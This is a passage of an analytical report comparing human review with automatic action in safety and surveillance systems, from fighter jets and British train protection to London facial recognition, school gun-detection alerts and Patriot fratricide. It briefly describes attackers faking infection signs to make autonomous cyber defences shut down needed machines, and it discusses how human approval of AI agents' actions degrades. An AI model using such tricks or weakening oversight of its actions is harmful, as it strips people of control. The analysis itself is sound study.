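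AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count as 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. An earlier AFRL article gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*, and JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes the company's head in Israel giving the same numbers.

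Counting a save requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. In 2016, a student fainted in a turn of more than 8 g, and his jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet. His instructor, watching from another jet, could not tell at first whether the student or the system had pulled out. The cockpit display recording later showed that the student had lost consciousness and the system had taken over. The first save is less clear-cut. That pilot was awake and pulled up himself at 7 g, so the aircraft recovered at a higher altitude than it would have under the system alone. The argument for counting it as a save is that the system should act only when a pilot can no longer recover unaided.

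The number of saves is also reported without flying hours, so it doesn't give a rate. According to Colonel Pete Mapes, the pilot and physician whose review revived the programme, it had once stalled because an earlier study of accidents left out flying hours. The pattern became clear to him only when he added them. An AFRL expert now considers ground collisions "essentially solved" on the F-16s with the system. Comparing ground collisions per flying hour before and after 2014 would test that claim better than a list of rescued pilots.

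### Trains: a warning the driver can cancel and a brake that acts by itself

British trains carry two systems that guard against passing a red signal. The older one, the Automatic Warning System (AWS), rings a bell in the cab as the train approaches a green signal and sounds a horn for any other. After the horn, the driver must press a button within a few seconds or the train brakes. This makes AWS closer to a system that acts unless a person stops it than to a pure warning. It depends on drivers not pressing the button out of habit.

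McLeod, Walker and Mills, in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, surveyed 277 train drivers, and 56% said they had cancelled a warning automatically at least once, mostly a few times. The researchers also examined a small sample of data from a train's recorder. In 7 of 11 warnings, the driver was pressing the button before the horn started. In the other four, the average response took 0.6 seconds. The driver accelerated after five of the 11 warnings, which is usually correct because the horn also sounds for speed restrictions and for signals that don't yet require braking. Between 1996 and 2002, the most common cause of passing a red signal was a driver cancelling the warning correctly and then failing to brake.

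The newer system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast, without waiting for the driver to respond to a warning. A button in the cab overrides the stop at a red signal for 60 seconds so that the train can pass. Trials began in 1997, and regulators sped up installation after a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in 1999 and 31 people died. By the end of 2003, the railway had installed TPWS at about 13,000 signals, mostly those protecting junctions.

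The estimated risk from trains passing red signals fell by 92% between March 2001 and March 2007, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey, 18 August 2006* (2007), which credits TPWS with most of the fall. AWS stayed in use throughout, so the figures compare AWS alone with AWS backed by TPWS. *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), a draft by the Train Protection Strategy Group, an industry body, also credits a campaign against passing red signals and the withdrawal of old carriages. Nobody has separated the three effects in these figures.

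Drivers still pass red signals. The Strategy Group counted 291 cases in 2014, and *Britains railways still safest in Europe*, from the industry's safety and standards board (RSSB), gives 307 for 2018/19. TPWS mostly acts after the mistake, stopping the train before it reaches the point where it could hit another. The risk measure reflects this by estimating how likely each train was to get that far and how bad a collision would have been. RailStaff (2017) reports that, by 2017, no one had died because of a train passing a red signal since Ladbroke Grove.

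The risk has risen from its lowest level. RSSB's 2018/19 figures show a rise from 34% to 63% of the 2006 level, and RSSB's *Train operations* describes another marked rise in 2023/24. A few trains that reached the danger point caused the later rise, so the measure can jump from year to year. RAIB asks in its *Annual report for 2022* whether a system introduced as a stopgap twenty years earlier still reduces the risk enough.

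### Correct stops that drivers undo

On 18 August 2006, the driver of a freight train at Purley, south of London, saw a green signal meant for the next platform and took it for his own. He passed his red signal, and TPWS stopped the train 35 metres beyond it. The rules required him to call the signaller before moving again. Instead, he removed and reinserted the key that controls the locomotive, which reset TPWS, and drove on. The train ran through points set the wrong way and stopped at the next signal, about 1.5 kilometres further on. No one was hurt.

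Railway staff call this "reset and continue". The driver was convinced that he had a green signal, so an automatic stop made no sense to him. He had pressed the TPWS override button a few minutes earlier while leaving the yard, which probably added to the confusion. The cab display did not help either, because the same flashing light can mean a stop by TPWS or by AWS. McLeod and colleagues had listed almost the same sequence as a risky situation, in which a driver mistakes a TPWS stop for an AWS fault, resets it and leaves.

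The Strategy Group counted 929 occasions up to the end of 2014 when TPWS stopped a train that had passed a red signal and whose driver had not braked. On 41 of them, or 4.4%, the driver reset the system and continued. TPWS failed to work properly in 5, or 0.3%, of the 1,770 cases between 2002 and 2013 when it should have braked, and in two of those 5 staff had already isolated it because of a known fault. Drivers therefore undid correct stops at about 16 times the rate at which the system failed to make them, though the two counts cover somewhat different cases and periods. RSSB estimated that the safety benefit lost through resets was equal to 13% of the remaining risk.

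A driver can still override an automatic stop with other equipment. In 2020 a Chiltern Railways driver passed a red signal, and a tripcock, an older mechanical device, stopped his train. He did not remember the signal and believed the stop was spurious. According to RAIB (2021), he reset the device without permission, drove on and stopped about 23 metres from a stationary Underground train. RAIB considered fatigue the probable reason he missed the signal, and it may also have affected his decision to continue.

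In these cases, fully automating the stop moved the human check to the restart, where a driver who had just made a mistake was the first to judge whether the stop was correct. The rules also involve the signaller, who can see where the trains are. At Purley the equipment let the driver restart without the signaller, and RAIB recommended preventing drivers from using the key to reset it.

### Stopping for nothing

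Drivers had some reason to distrust TPWS. The railway had also installed it at about 1,150 permanent speed restrictions and at the ends of platform tracks, where it often braked trains whose drivers were already slowing safely. In 2004 and 2005 it stopped or slowed trains at speed restrictions 59 times a month on average. By 2012 to 2014 the average had fallen to 36, mainly because drivers had learned where this happened and changed how they drove. Even then, TPWS intervened at speed restrictions roughly four to six times for every train it stopped after an unnoticed red signal.

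An unnecessary stop delays a train by only a few minutes, but its effect on the driver may matter more. RSSB's researchers linked unnecessary braking to reset and continue, because drivers who have seen the system brake unnecessarily are more likely to believe it has done so again. They also found that drivers reported only about a third of brake applications, partly to avoid the paperwork. The industry later judged that it would have to cut unnecessary braking at speed restrictions by more than half to make a real difference to resets. It adjusted the equipment at platform ends and specified clearer cab lights for new trains, but left the decision on older trains to each operator because of the cost.

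Police records include a car's false activation only if it ends in a crash. The closest proxy is how often another vehicle hits the car from behind, which in Cicchino's study was 20% more often for cars with a warning and automatic braking than for cars with neither. Suppose that cars with neither system hit others 100 times and are hit 100 times. Cars with only a warning would then be in slightly fewer rear-end crashes (73 + 87 = 160) than cars that also brake (50 + 120 = 170). The 2016 version of the study has a similar result for crashes of every kind, with a reduction of 12% for the warning alone and 6% with braking, though the 6% could be chance.

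The cars may have been braking for real hazards, since a car that stops just in time also gives the driver behind less room. The low-speed Volvo system braked without any warning, yet cars with it were hit less often. Still, a comparison that counts only the crashes a car causes leaves out some of the harm from automatic action. The PARTS method can't measure that harm at all, because it uses the struck cars as its baseline.

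Neither AFRL nor Lockheed Martin says how many needless pull-ups the F-16 system has made in service, so these can't be compared with the number of saves. The system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in test flights without a failure, but those tests were deliberate dives and don't measure how often it interferes with ordinary flying.

### A person still at the controls

In all of these comparisons, a person drives or flies until the last moment. The driver of a car with automatic braking still watches the road and avoids nearly all hazards without help, and the system brakes for a second or two when the driver fails to avoid one. The studies therefore test removing the person only from the final step. They don't estimate how often the same car would crash with nobody driving, and crashes that happen while a person supervises automated driving are a separate question.

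The final step also differs from other monitoring because braking or pulling up is nearly always the right response to an imminent collision, lasts a few seconds, and then returns control to the person. The closest equivalent at the checkpoint would be a belt that stops automatically when the software raises an alarm, with an officer still there to look at the bag. Sending armed police in response to an alarm is different because a needless response may last much longer and do much more harm.

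At Purley, people outside the freight train's cab helped prevent a collision. A passenger train had a green signal and had started to leave the next platform on a route that crossed the freight train's path. The passenger train's driver saw the danger and stopped before reaching the signal. When the freight train moved off again, the signaller saw this on his panel and turned the next signal red. He couldn't call the freight train's driver directly because the locomotive had no suitable radio.

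## Field records from policing, shops and security operations

The rail industry could count how often drivers undid a correct stop, because the equipment registers a train that passes a red signal. Police forces and companies also publish counts of the alarms they handle in live work. These counts have an advantage over most experiments because the threats are real and occur at their natural rate. But they leave out missed threats, such as a wanted man who walks past a camera without the software recognising him.

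### Live facial recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, puts cameras on vans in busy streets and, more recently, on lampposts. The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes how software compares each passing face with a *watchlist* of about 17,000 people, mostly drawn from custody photographs. Some are wanted for arrest, while others are free but must keep to conditions set by a court.

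The Metropolitan Police use alarm-only review for live facial recognition, with one human check at the screen and another on the street. The software alerts an officer if the similarity score reaches a threshold. According to the force's *Arrest landmark for Met officers using live facial recognition*, the officer looks at the match and decides whether to speak to the person. Officers then check court orders and other information before they decide on an arrest.

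The force's latest annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025. (No 2026 edition has appeared, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.) A press release on the report, the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), gives more than 3 million faces, 10 false alerts and 962 arrests. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, adds that there were 2,077 alerts in 203 deployments. That allows two false alert rates:

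$$\text{per face} = \frac{10}{3{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0003\%$$

$$\text{per alert} = \frac{10}{2{,}077} \approx 0.5\%$$

The force publicises the rate of mistakes per face. The rate per alert is about 1,400 times as high, although both count the same ten mistakes, because only about one face in 1,400 sets off an alert. The rate per face measures how likely the camera is to wrongly pick out a passer-by. An officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs the rate per alert.

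The Metropolitan Police's false alert rates are low both per face scanned and per alert, but a system can have a low rate per face and a high rate per alert. The British Transport Police, which polices the railways, scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations between February and July 2026. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that the system raised only one alert in 18 deployments, which was false. The false alert rate was 0.0002% per face, slightly lower than the Metropolitan Police's, but 100% per alert.

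The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment of the year. The rows for January to August add up to about 4.0 million faces, 2,372 alerts and 13 false alerts, so both rates are nearly the same as in the annual report. The force classes about 37 other alerts as true but unconfirmed. If all of those were wrong too, the rate per alert would still be about 2%.

A strict threshold explains much of this. Checking 4.0 million faces against a watchlist of nearly 18,000 people takes about 70 billion comparisons. Only 13 led to a false alert, or about one in 5 billion. A threshold that let through one pair of strangers in 100,000, like the one in the earlier database example, would have raised about 700,000 false alerts.

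Older figures are a poor guide to how live facial recognition (LFR) performs now. Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* says that false alerts outnumbered true ones across British forces every year from 2017 to 2020, but that true alerts have been the majority every year since 2022. In London, false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to the South East Londoner. The 2020 figure could be based on as few as eight alerts, seven of them false, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

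The Metropolitan Police piloted the fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 470,000 passers-by, 173 arrests and one false alert, again about 0.0002% per face. It doesn't give the total number of alerts, but the deployment list records 161 alerts and 89 arrests in central Croydon from January to March. If the ratio of alerts to arrests was the same in the first half of the pilot, there were about 310 alerts in total, and about 0.3% of them were false.

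The force also says that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier. That comparison doesn't include a similar area without cameras, and it doesn't measure errors.

### What officers did with the alerts

The software wrongly flagged ten people in the annual report period. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. In Croydon, officers stopped the one person wrongly flagged and let them go after a brief conversation. The force says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert.

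Officers checking alerts on the screen seem to have rejected at most four of 2,077 as mistaken, so the result was almost the same as if the software had sent someone to every alert. The check on the pavement mattered more because a few questions and an identity document, like a hand search of a bag, provide information that isn't in the picture.

That check can also fail. In February 2024, the software mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for someone on the watchlist. The *South East Londoner* reports that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. Thompson and the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the force's use of the technology in court and lost in April 2026.

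His case is a single incident that predates the annual report period, but it shows how much the harm from a false alert depends on the officers who respond to it. It also fits the experiment in which a "same person" label made volunteers more willing to accept a match. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* cites research suggesting that live facial recognition changes whom officers find suspicious and so weakens the human check.

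The Metropolitan Police's commissioner says in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts. An audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the force neither refreshes this training nor officially records who has completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

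The largest human contribution is not in the false alert rate at all. An alert counts as true if the software has recognised the right person, whether or not that person has done anything wrong. Over the first eight months of 2026, the outcomes on the deployment list add up as follows:

- 1,230 alerts led to an arrest.
- 263 had some other outcome.
- 862 ended with no action.
- 17 have no recorded outcome.

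Only 13 alerts were false, so officers took no action in about 850 cases where the software was right. Officers may have failed to reach some of these people. Others were on the watchlist only because of court conditions and were keeping to them. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. A system that ordered an arrest after every alert would have had the other 27 wrongly arrested, even though it had identified them correctly. Better face matching can't prevent such arrests, although a link to up-to-date court records might prevent some of them.

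False alerts may also affect some groups more than others. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. If everyone who passed the cameras had the same chance of a false alert, the chance of eight or more of the ten being black would be less than 5% unless close to half of the passers-by were black. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because false alerts go to people who resemble someone on it. The force may have allowed for both in its own test.

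### Shops

A shop that matches customers' faces against a list of known offenders usually wants to keep the offenders out, not have them arrested. Fraser Sampson drew this distinction when he commented on the rail trial. He is a former British surveillance camera commissioner and a non-executive director of Facewatch, which sells facial recognition to retailers. If the system works, some thieves stay away, so a count of alerts doesn't include them.

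A false match in a shop also has different consequences from one in a police stop, because shop staff can't look up court records and have less power to establish who someone is. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, filed a complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Eurasia Review's *When AI Cameras Invent A Journey Nobody Took* recounts one of its allegations, that an 11-year-old girl was stopped and searched because of a false match. The allegation illustrates how a shop can take serious mistaken action over a software error without police involvement, though a single case doesn't give an error rate.

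A check by trained staff, like the one Foodstuffs North Island used in a New Zealand supermarket trial, is meant to catch the error before anyone approaches the customer. How well it works depends on what information the staff have. Staff who see only the two pictures face the same difficulty as the passport officers with their lists of lookalikes. A shop assistant who remembers the earlier incident, or can see that the customer is a child, has information the software may lack.

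Eurasia Review also describes an error that counts of false matches leave out. Some systems follow a person from camera to camera and join the sightings into one route. In a hospital, for example, one camera might film somebody entering the pharmacy and another might film a nurse crossing the lobby six minutes later, with no camera covering the corridor between them. The software may treat both as the same person and report that the nurse has left the pharmacy. A security officer who checks the two clips finds nothing wrong, because both are genuine. Rejecting the link on the screen isn't always enough, since the claim may already be in a shift report or a disciplinary file.

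### Number plates and gunshots

Officers in London can take nearly every alert seriously, but police in Oakland, California, cannot do the same with alerts from number-plate readers, which photograph passing cars and compare the plates with lists of stolen and wanted vehicles. Origo, a Hungarian news site, reports that 293 cameras made by the company Flock Safety raised 1,099,837 alerts in Oakland in 2025. More than 620,000 were for stolen plates or cars, but statistics showed only about 3,000 such thefts that year.

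That comes to about 200 alerts per theft, mainly because each camera raises a separate alert when the same stolen car drives past. Cars stolen elsewhere or in earlier years may account for some of the rest. (The article puts the excess at seventy times, which doesn't match its own figures.)

Alerts sounded across the city about every 29 seconds, day and night. Alarms in the two busier Swedish emergency departments sounded at about the same rate, but staff there still confirmed the serious ones within seconds. Oakland's officers ignore the alerts, according to Origo. A nurse is a few steps from the patient, while an officer may be miles from a moving car. The head of Flock Safety, who has an interest in the explanation, says forces with limited resources find the alerts hard to handle.

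A repeat alert about a stolen car is still correct, although Origo calls it a false alarm. Even with a positive predictive value close to 100%, the alerts would be useless to an officer who gets 3,000 a day. If the software merged all sightings of a car into one case, the thefts of 2025 would have produced about eight new cases a day. That would help more than a better camera or a more careful reviewer. Officers currently make the formal decision on every alert, and each stolen car they could have stopped but ignored is a miss.

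Errors in gunshot detection are hard to count. Microphones pick up a bang, and in some systems a person listens to the recording before the police go out. If officers find nothing at the scene, the noise may have been a firework, or somebody may have fired a gun and taken the cartridge case away. Auditors can count the visits that turned up evidence of a shooting, but the rest are a mixture of true and false alarms. Auditors also can't tell from the alerts how often the listener dismissed a real shot. They can learn of that mistake only if a victim or a witness contacts the police.

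### Cyber alerts

Companies face a similar volume of alerts from the software that monitors their computer networks. Analysts in a *security operations centre* (SOC) decide which ones need a response. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, puts the number at more than 3,000 a day for an enterprise. In a 2025 survey by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, two-thirds of teams could not keep up. In many organisations, nearly half of all alerts are never investigated.

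Reviewing 3,000 alerts at five minutes each takes 250 hours, a day's work for about 31 analysts. Leaving an alert unopened has the same effect as letting software dismiss it, except that the software would at least apply some rule to choose which alerts to dismiss. A company with such a backlog has no review at all for half of its alerts, though it may believe that humans review everything.

The alternative is to let software respond by itself, for example by cutting an infected laptop off from the network. Another SANS paper, Marcio Enriquez's *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (2026), examines how attackers could fake the signs of an infection to make the defence system shut down machines that the business needs. A false alarm rate from ordinary days would be far too optimistic here, because the attackers are trying to cause false alarms. Enriquez calls for limits on what the software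 may do and which accounts it may act on.

These figures and warnings show that analysts are overloaded and that automatic responses can do damage, but not whether human review or full automation makes fewer consequential errors. Determining that requires a count of missed intrusions and needless shutdowns under both.

### Does approval wear out?

In a June 2026 interview with the technology news site The Register, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued that human approval is not necessarily the best safeguard. He said people who approve the actions of AI agents do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*).

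His explanation is the *normalization of deviance*, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal practice. His example is alarm fatigue in an emergency room. He proposes replacing approval at each step with a named person who remains responsible for everything an agent does. The agent would have narrow permissions and its own identity in the logs, and automatic safeguards would limit what it can do.

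Hembree points out that Amazon would profit from this, because customers can run many more AI agents if nobody has to approve each action. The article also quotes a Google Cloud executive who describes a similar move in cyber defence, from keeping people in the loop to letting AI lead under human oversight.

Rick Bentley and Abhik Sarkar take the opposite side. They too have a commercial interest, because Bentley runs the AI video surveillance company Cloudastructure and Sarkar directs machine learning there. In *Humans in AI*, Bentley and Sarkar (2024) agree that people tire when they watch video for hours, and would leave the watching to software, but they want a person to judge what it finds. For example, software can detect a group of people in an apartment garage after midnight, but Bentley and Sarkar think it can't reliably tell someone unlocking a car with a key from someone using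 a crowbar. A remote guard can look more closely, speak to the people over a loudspeaker and call the police if necessary.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bentley and Sarkar expect to feed the guards' decisions back into the software so that it can take over more of the guards' work, and they admit that a person may be too slow in some situations. Their claim about keys and crowbars dates from 2024 and would need retesting with current software. Neither side gives error counts.

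Brandwine's prediction is plausible but too general. It doesn't fit the air traffic controllers who kept responding to true alerts despite many false ones, or the X-ray screeners who worked a full hour without a decline in performance. What people learn from repetition also depends on how often the alarms are correct. Oakland's officers have learned to ignore them. A London officer, who sees about 200 correct alerts for each false one, has more reason to learn to believe every alert, and would then be more likely to treat someone like Thompson as a suspect.

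Bentley and Sarkar's guard has a better chance than either, because the guard can get new information by watching what happens next and the first response is a voice from a loudspeaker. If the people in the garage live there, the mistake only annoys them for a moment. These advantages have little to do with human judgement in general.

### The counts side by side

A dash means that the sources don't give the figure. The second and third rows overlap from January to March 2026.

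| System | Cases scanned | Alarms | Known false alarms | Rejected before a stop | False actions | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | over 3 million faces | 2,077 | 10 | up to 4 | 6 short stops | – |
| Metropolitan Police, Jan to Aug 2026 | about 4.0 million faces | 2,372 | 13 | – | – | – |
| Croydon fixed cameras, Oct 2025 to Mar 2026 | over 470,000 people | – | 1 | 0 | 1 short stop | – |
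| British Transport Police, Feb to July 2026 | over 500,000 faces | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Western Australia Police, trial | over 900,000 faces | 209 | – | – | – | – |
| Sussex Police, three months | – | 61 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Rite Aid shops | – | – | – | – | 1 search (alleged) | – |
| Oakland number plates, 2025 | – | 1,099,837 | – | – | – | – |
| Enterprise cyber alerts, per day | – | over 3,000 | – | – | – | – |

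Most of these figures come from the organisations that run the systems, and police officers decide which of their own alerts to call false. None of the records include the number of misses. In 2026 the London software raised 2,359 alerts that the force did not class as false. If the software recognised 90% of the people on the watchlist who walked past, it missed about 260 of them; if it recognised half, it missed about 2,360, and the published figures would be the same either way.

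The rail trial raises the same doubt. At the London rate of one alert for every 1,700 faces, half a million faces would have produced about 300 alerts, but the trial produced only one. The transport police may have used a much shorter watchlist, fewer wanted people may take the train, or the cameras may have failed to recognise them. Western Australia's police use the same algorithm, NEC's NeoFace M40, and got one alert for every 4,300 faces, so the algorithm alone doesn't explain the difference.

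Sussex Police had 61 alerts in three months, all correct, and Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports this as "100 percent" accuracy. That figure doesn't count the wanted people a system misses, so a system that correctly recognised one and missed sixty others would also score 100 percent.

Reviewers' misses are just as hard to find. In London, the force counted four alerts as false without speaking to the people concerned. If an officer at the screen had wrongly rejected a true match, the wanted person would have walked on, and the force would have counted the officer's mistake as the software's.

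## Investigations of accidents and false alarms

Counts from live systems show how often alarms are wrong, but rarely how a particular mistake got past the people meant to stop it. Accident investigators can reconstruct that from logs, recordings and interviews. Four questions make their cases comparable: where the error arose, whether a person could have seen it, whether there was time to correct it, and whether the right decision, if anyone made it, took effect. Most experiments leave out the last question because they treat a participant's answer as the outcome.

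### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had a bag of crisps. Omnilert's software, which searches the school's camera images for firearms, raised an alert for a possible gun.

The district uses alarm-only review. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff look at each alert and either validate it and notify the police, or cancel it, after which nobody should take further action. Principals and some other staff receive the alerts too, but only for their information. The district's timeline of that evening is short:

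| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The software's alert goes out for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety managers and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, who calls the local police station |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

According to Allen's account in WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, about eight police cars then pulled up, and officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him. They found no weapon.

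Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner gives the fullest account of its findings. The alert had reached 15 people, 5 in the school system and 10 in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone screen could easily overlook the text message saying the alert had been canceled. The principal reported noticing that message only after watching the video, trying to reach the safety staff and talking to the police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

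Human review at Kenwood reached the right decision quickly, and the police arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation, so there was plenty of time to act on it. But the cancellation was only another message. It didn't remove the alert from anyone's phone or stop a recipient from calling for help. The safety office was supposed to be the only route to the police, but there were up to 15 in practice.

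If each of 15 recipients had a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting on a cancelled alert, 2,000 cancelled alerts would produce three needless police responses on average. A shorter list of recipients would reduce that number, but more accurate reviewers wouldn't. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but the investigators could not verify this because the district had no attendance logs.

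Doubt about whether the object was a weapon may also have been lost as people passed the message on. *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a second-hand summary from UA.News, reports that the principal had received no Omnilert training and wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. Six minutes after the call, police were treating the incident as one involving a person with a weapon.

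*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that Omnilert told CBS News the system had "operated as designed". That is true only if "the system" excludes everything that happened after the alert was cancelled. The company also said that its own staff had verified the image before forwarding it to the district, so one human check confirmed the false alarm before the next rejected it.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at a moving object and does not consider race or gender. But software that doesn't use race as an input can still raise more false alarms on some groups of students than on others. Checking for this would require a count of false alerts by group.

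In 2026, Allen and three friends sued the district, the police and Omnilert, among others. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, the complaint alleges that the alert had a confidence rating of 90% and that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot, which he forwarded to the police. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports that the students also allege that the principal "overrode" the cancellation, and that the officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on any of these allegations. The claim that the principal overrode the cancellation conflicts with the inspector general's account, in which she had not noticed it. A system that locks cancelled alerts would help whether she reversed a correct decision or missed it, but training people to notice cancellations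 would help only if she missed it.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267* records that police later searched another school in the county, Parkville High, after an Omnilert alert and found no weapon. Under the district's procedure, staff should validate an alert before it reaches the police, so either the reviewers validated a false alarm or someone bypassed them again.

### A gun that raised no alarm

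On 22 January 2025, nine months before the Kenwood incident, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot a girl dead in the cafeteria, injured a boy and killed himself. The school's cameras ran the same company's software, which did not detect his gun. According to GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville* (2025), the software did react to the police who came to stop him.

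AI Directory's *Nashville school shooting survivor sues AI gun detection vendor* reports that, according to a district spokesperson, the student was too far from the cameras for an "accurate read". CBS News describes the gun as hidden. If the gun was visible but small and blurred, a lower detection threshold might have caught it, but would also have produced more false alarms for people to reject. If it was under his clothes, no threshold would have helped, and the school would have needed a metal detector or a bag search.

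Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. In the Antioch shooting, the system missed the handgun and the reviewers never had an alert to judge, so better reviewers would have made no difference. Landymore reports in *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* that a survivor has sued the company over the missed handgun.

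### The same face, checked again

Wrongful arrests after a face search usually involve several human checks. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues name Robert Williams's case as the first documented wrongful arrest in the United States caused by a false match.

In 2018, someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a search using a dim still from the shop's camera, in which the thief wore a cap and didn't face the lens. The results included an old driving-licence photo of Williams. A detective put the photo in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft itself. She picked Williams. In January 2020, officers arrested him outside his house in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

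An analyst, a detective and a witness had all confirmed the match, but all three worked from the same poor picture, and the software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in it. In the line-up, the witness, a contractor, was asked which of six men looked most like the thief. Someone chosen from a huge database for that resemblance is more likely to be picked than any of five fillers chosen by a detective, so the contractor's answer added very little evidence. Detroit accepted this point in a 2024 settlement with Williams. Its police may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one without independent evidence.

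New York's police made a similar mistake in 2025 with another man, Trevis Williams. A woman had reported that a delivery man exposed himself to her in a Manhattan building that February. The New York Times reported in August that a search with a grainy video image returned six candidates, and that an examiner picked Williams as a possible match. The result sheet included a warning that the match was not probable cause for an arrest. Detectives then put his photo in a line-up, the woman identified him, and police arrested him in April. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data placed him about 12 miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

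Unlike the Detroit contractor, the woman had seen the culprit, so her identification was stronger evidence. But she made it from a line-up that the software had helped to fill. The best evidence against the match did not depend on the face, and the police had months to collect it. Requiring someone to measure the suspect's height or check an alibi before the arrest would have done more to prevent the mistake than another look at the photograph.

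### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose radar and computers track and classify objects in the air. In one mode its crew must approve each launch, and in another it fires unless they stop it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry attributes the mistake to several failures. The Patriot classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because its flight path fitted the criteria. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's radio query, had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. They had trained to recognise threats in general but had little practice at identifying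 false alarms. If they had waited, the jet would probably have changed course and the computer would have reclassified it.

A person was involved in the decision, but the screen showed an approaching missile and almost nothing that contradicted it. Only waiting might have revealed the mistake. The crew believed they were the target, however, and waiting would have been the wrong choice against a real missile.

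On 2 April, a Patriot system shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer had ordered the launchers into a ready state as a precaution, without intending to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the training that taught operators to trust the software. It also gave a rough estimate of the opportunities for error, which investigations rarely do. With about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure would probably happen at least once. Two friendly aircraft were shot down, a tiny fraction of those encounters. But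 the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, so two of their eleven targets, or 18%, were friendly. The London figures differ in the same way when false alerts are counted per face and per alert.

The board recommended more operator involvement. A person made the final decision in the Tornado case and the crew still died, which suggests that more involvement would help only if operators also got better information about what they were looking at.

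### The supervisor in the test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then alternately as an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements and predicted her path again without it. It was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

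The car's automated system then waited one second, a delay Uber's engineers had added before emergency manoeuvres so that the car would not brake hard for hazards that didn't exist. At about 40 mph, the car covered roughly 18 metres in that second. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

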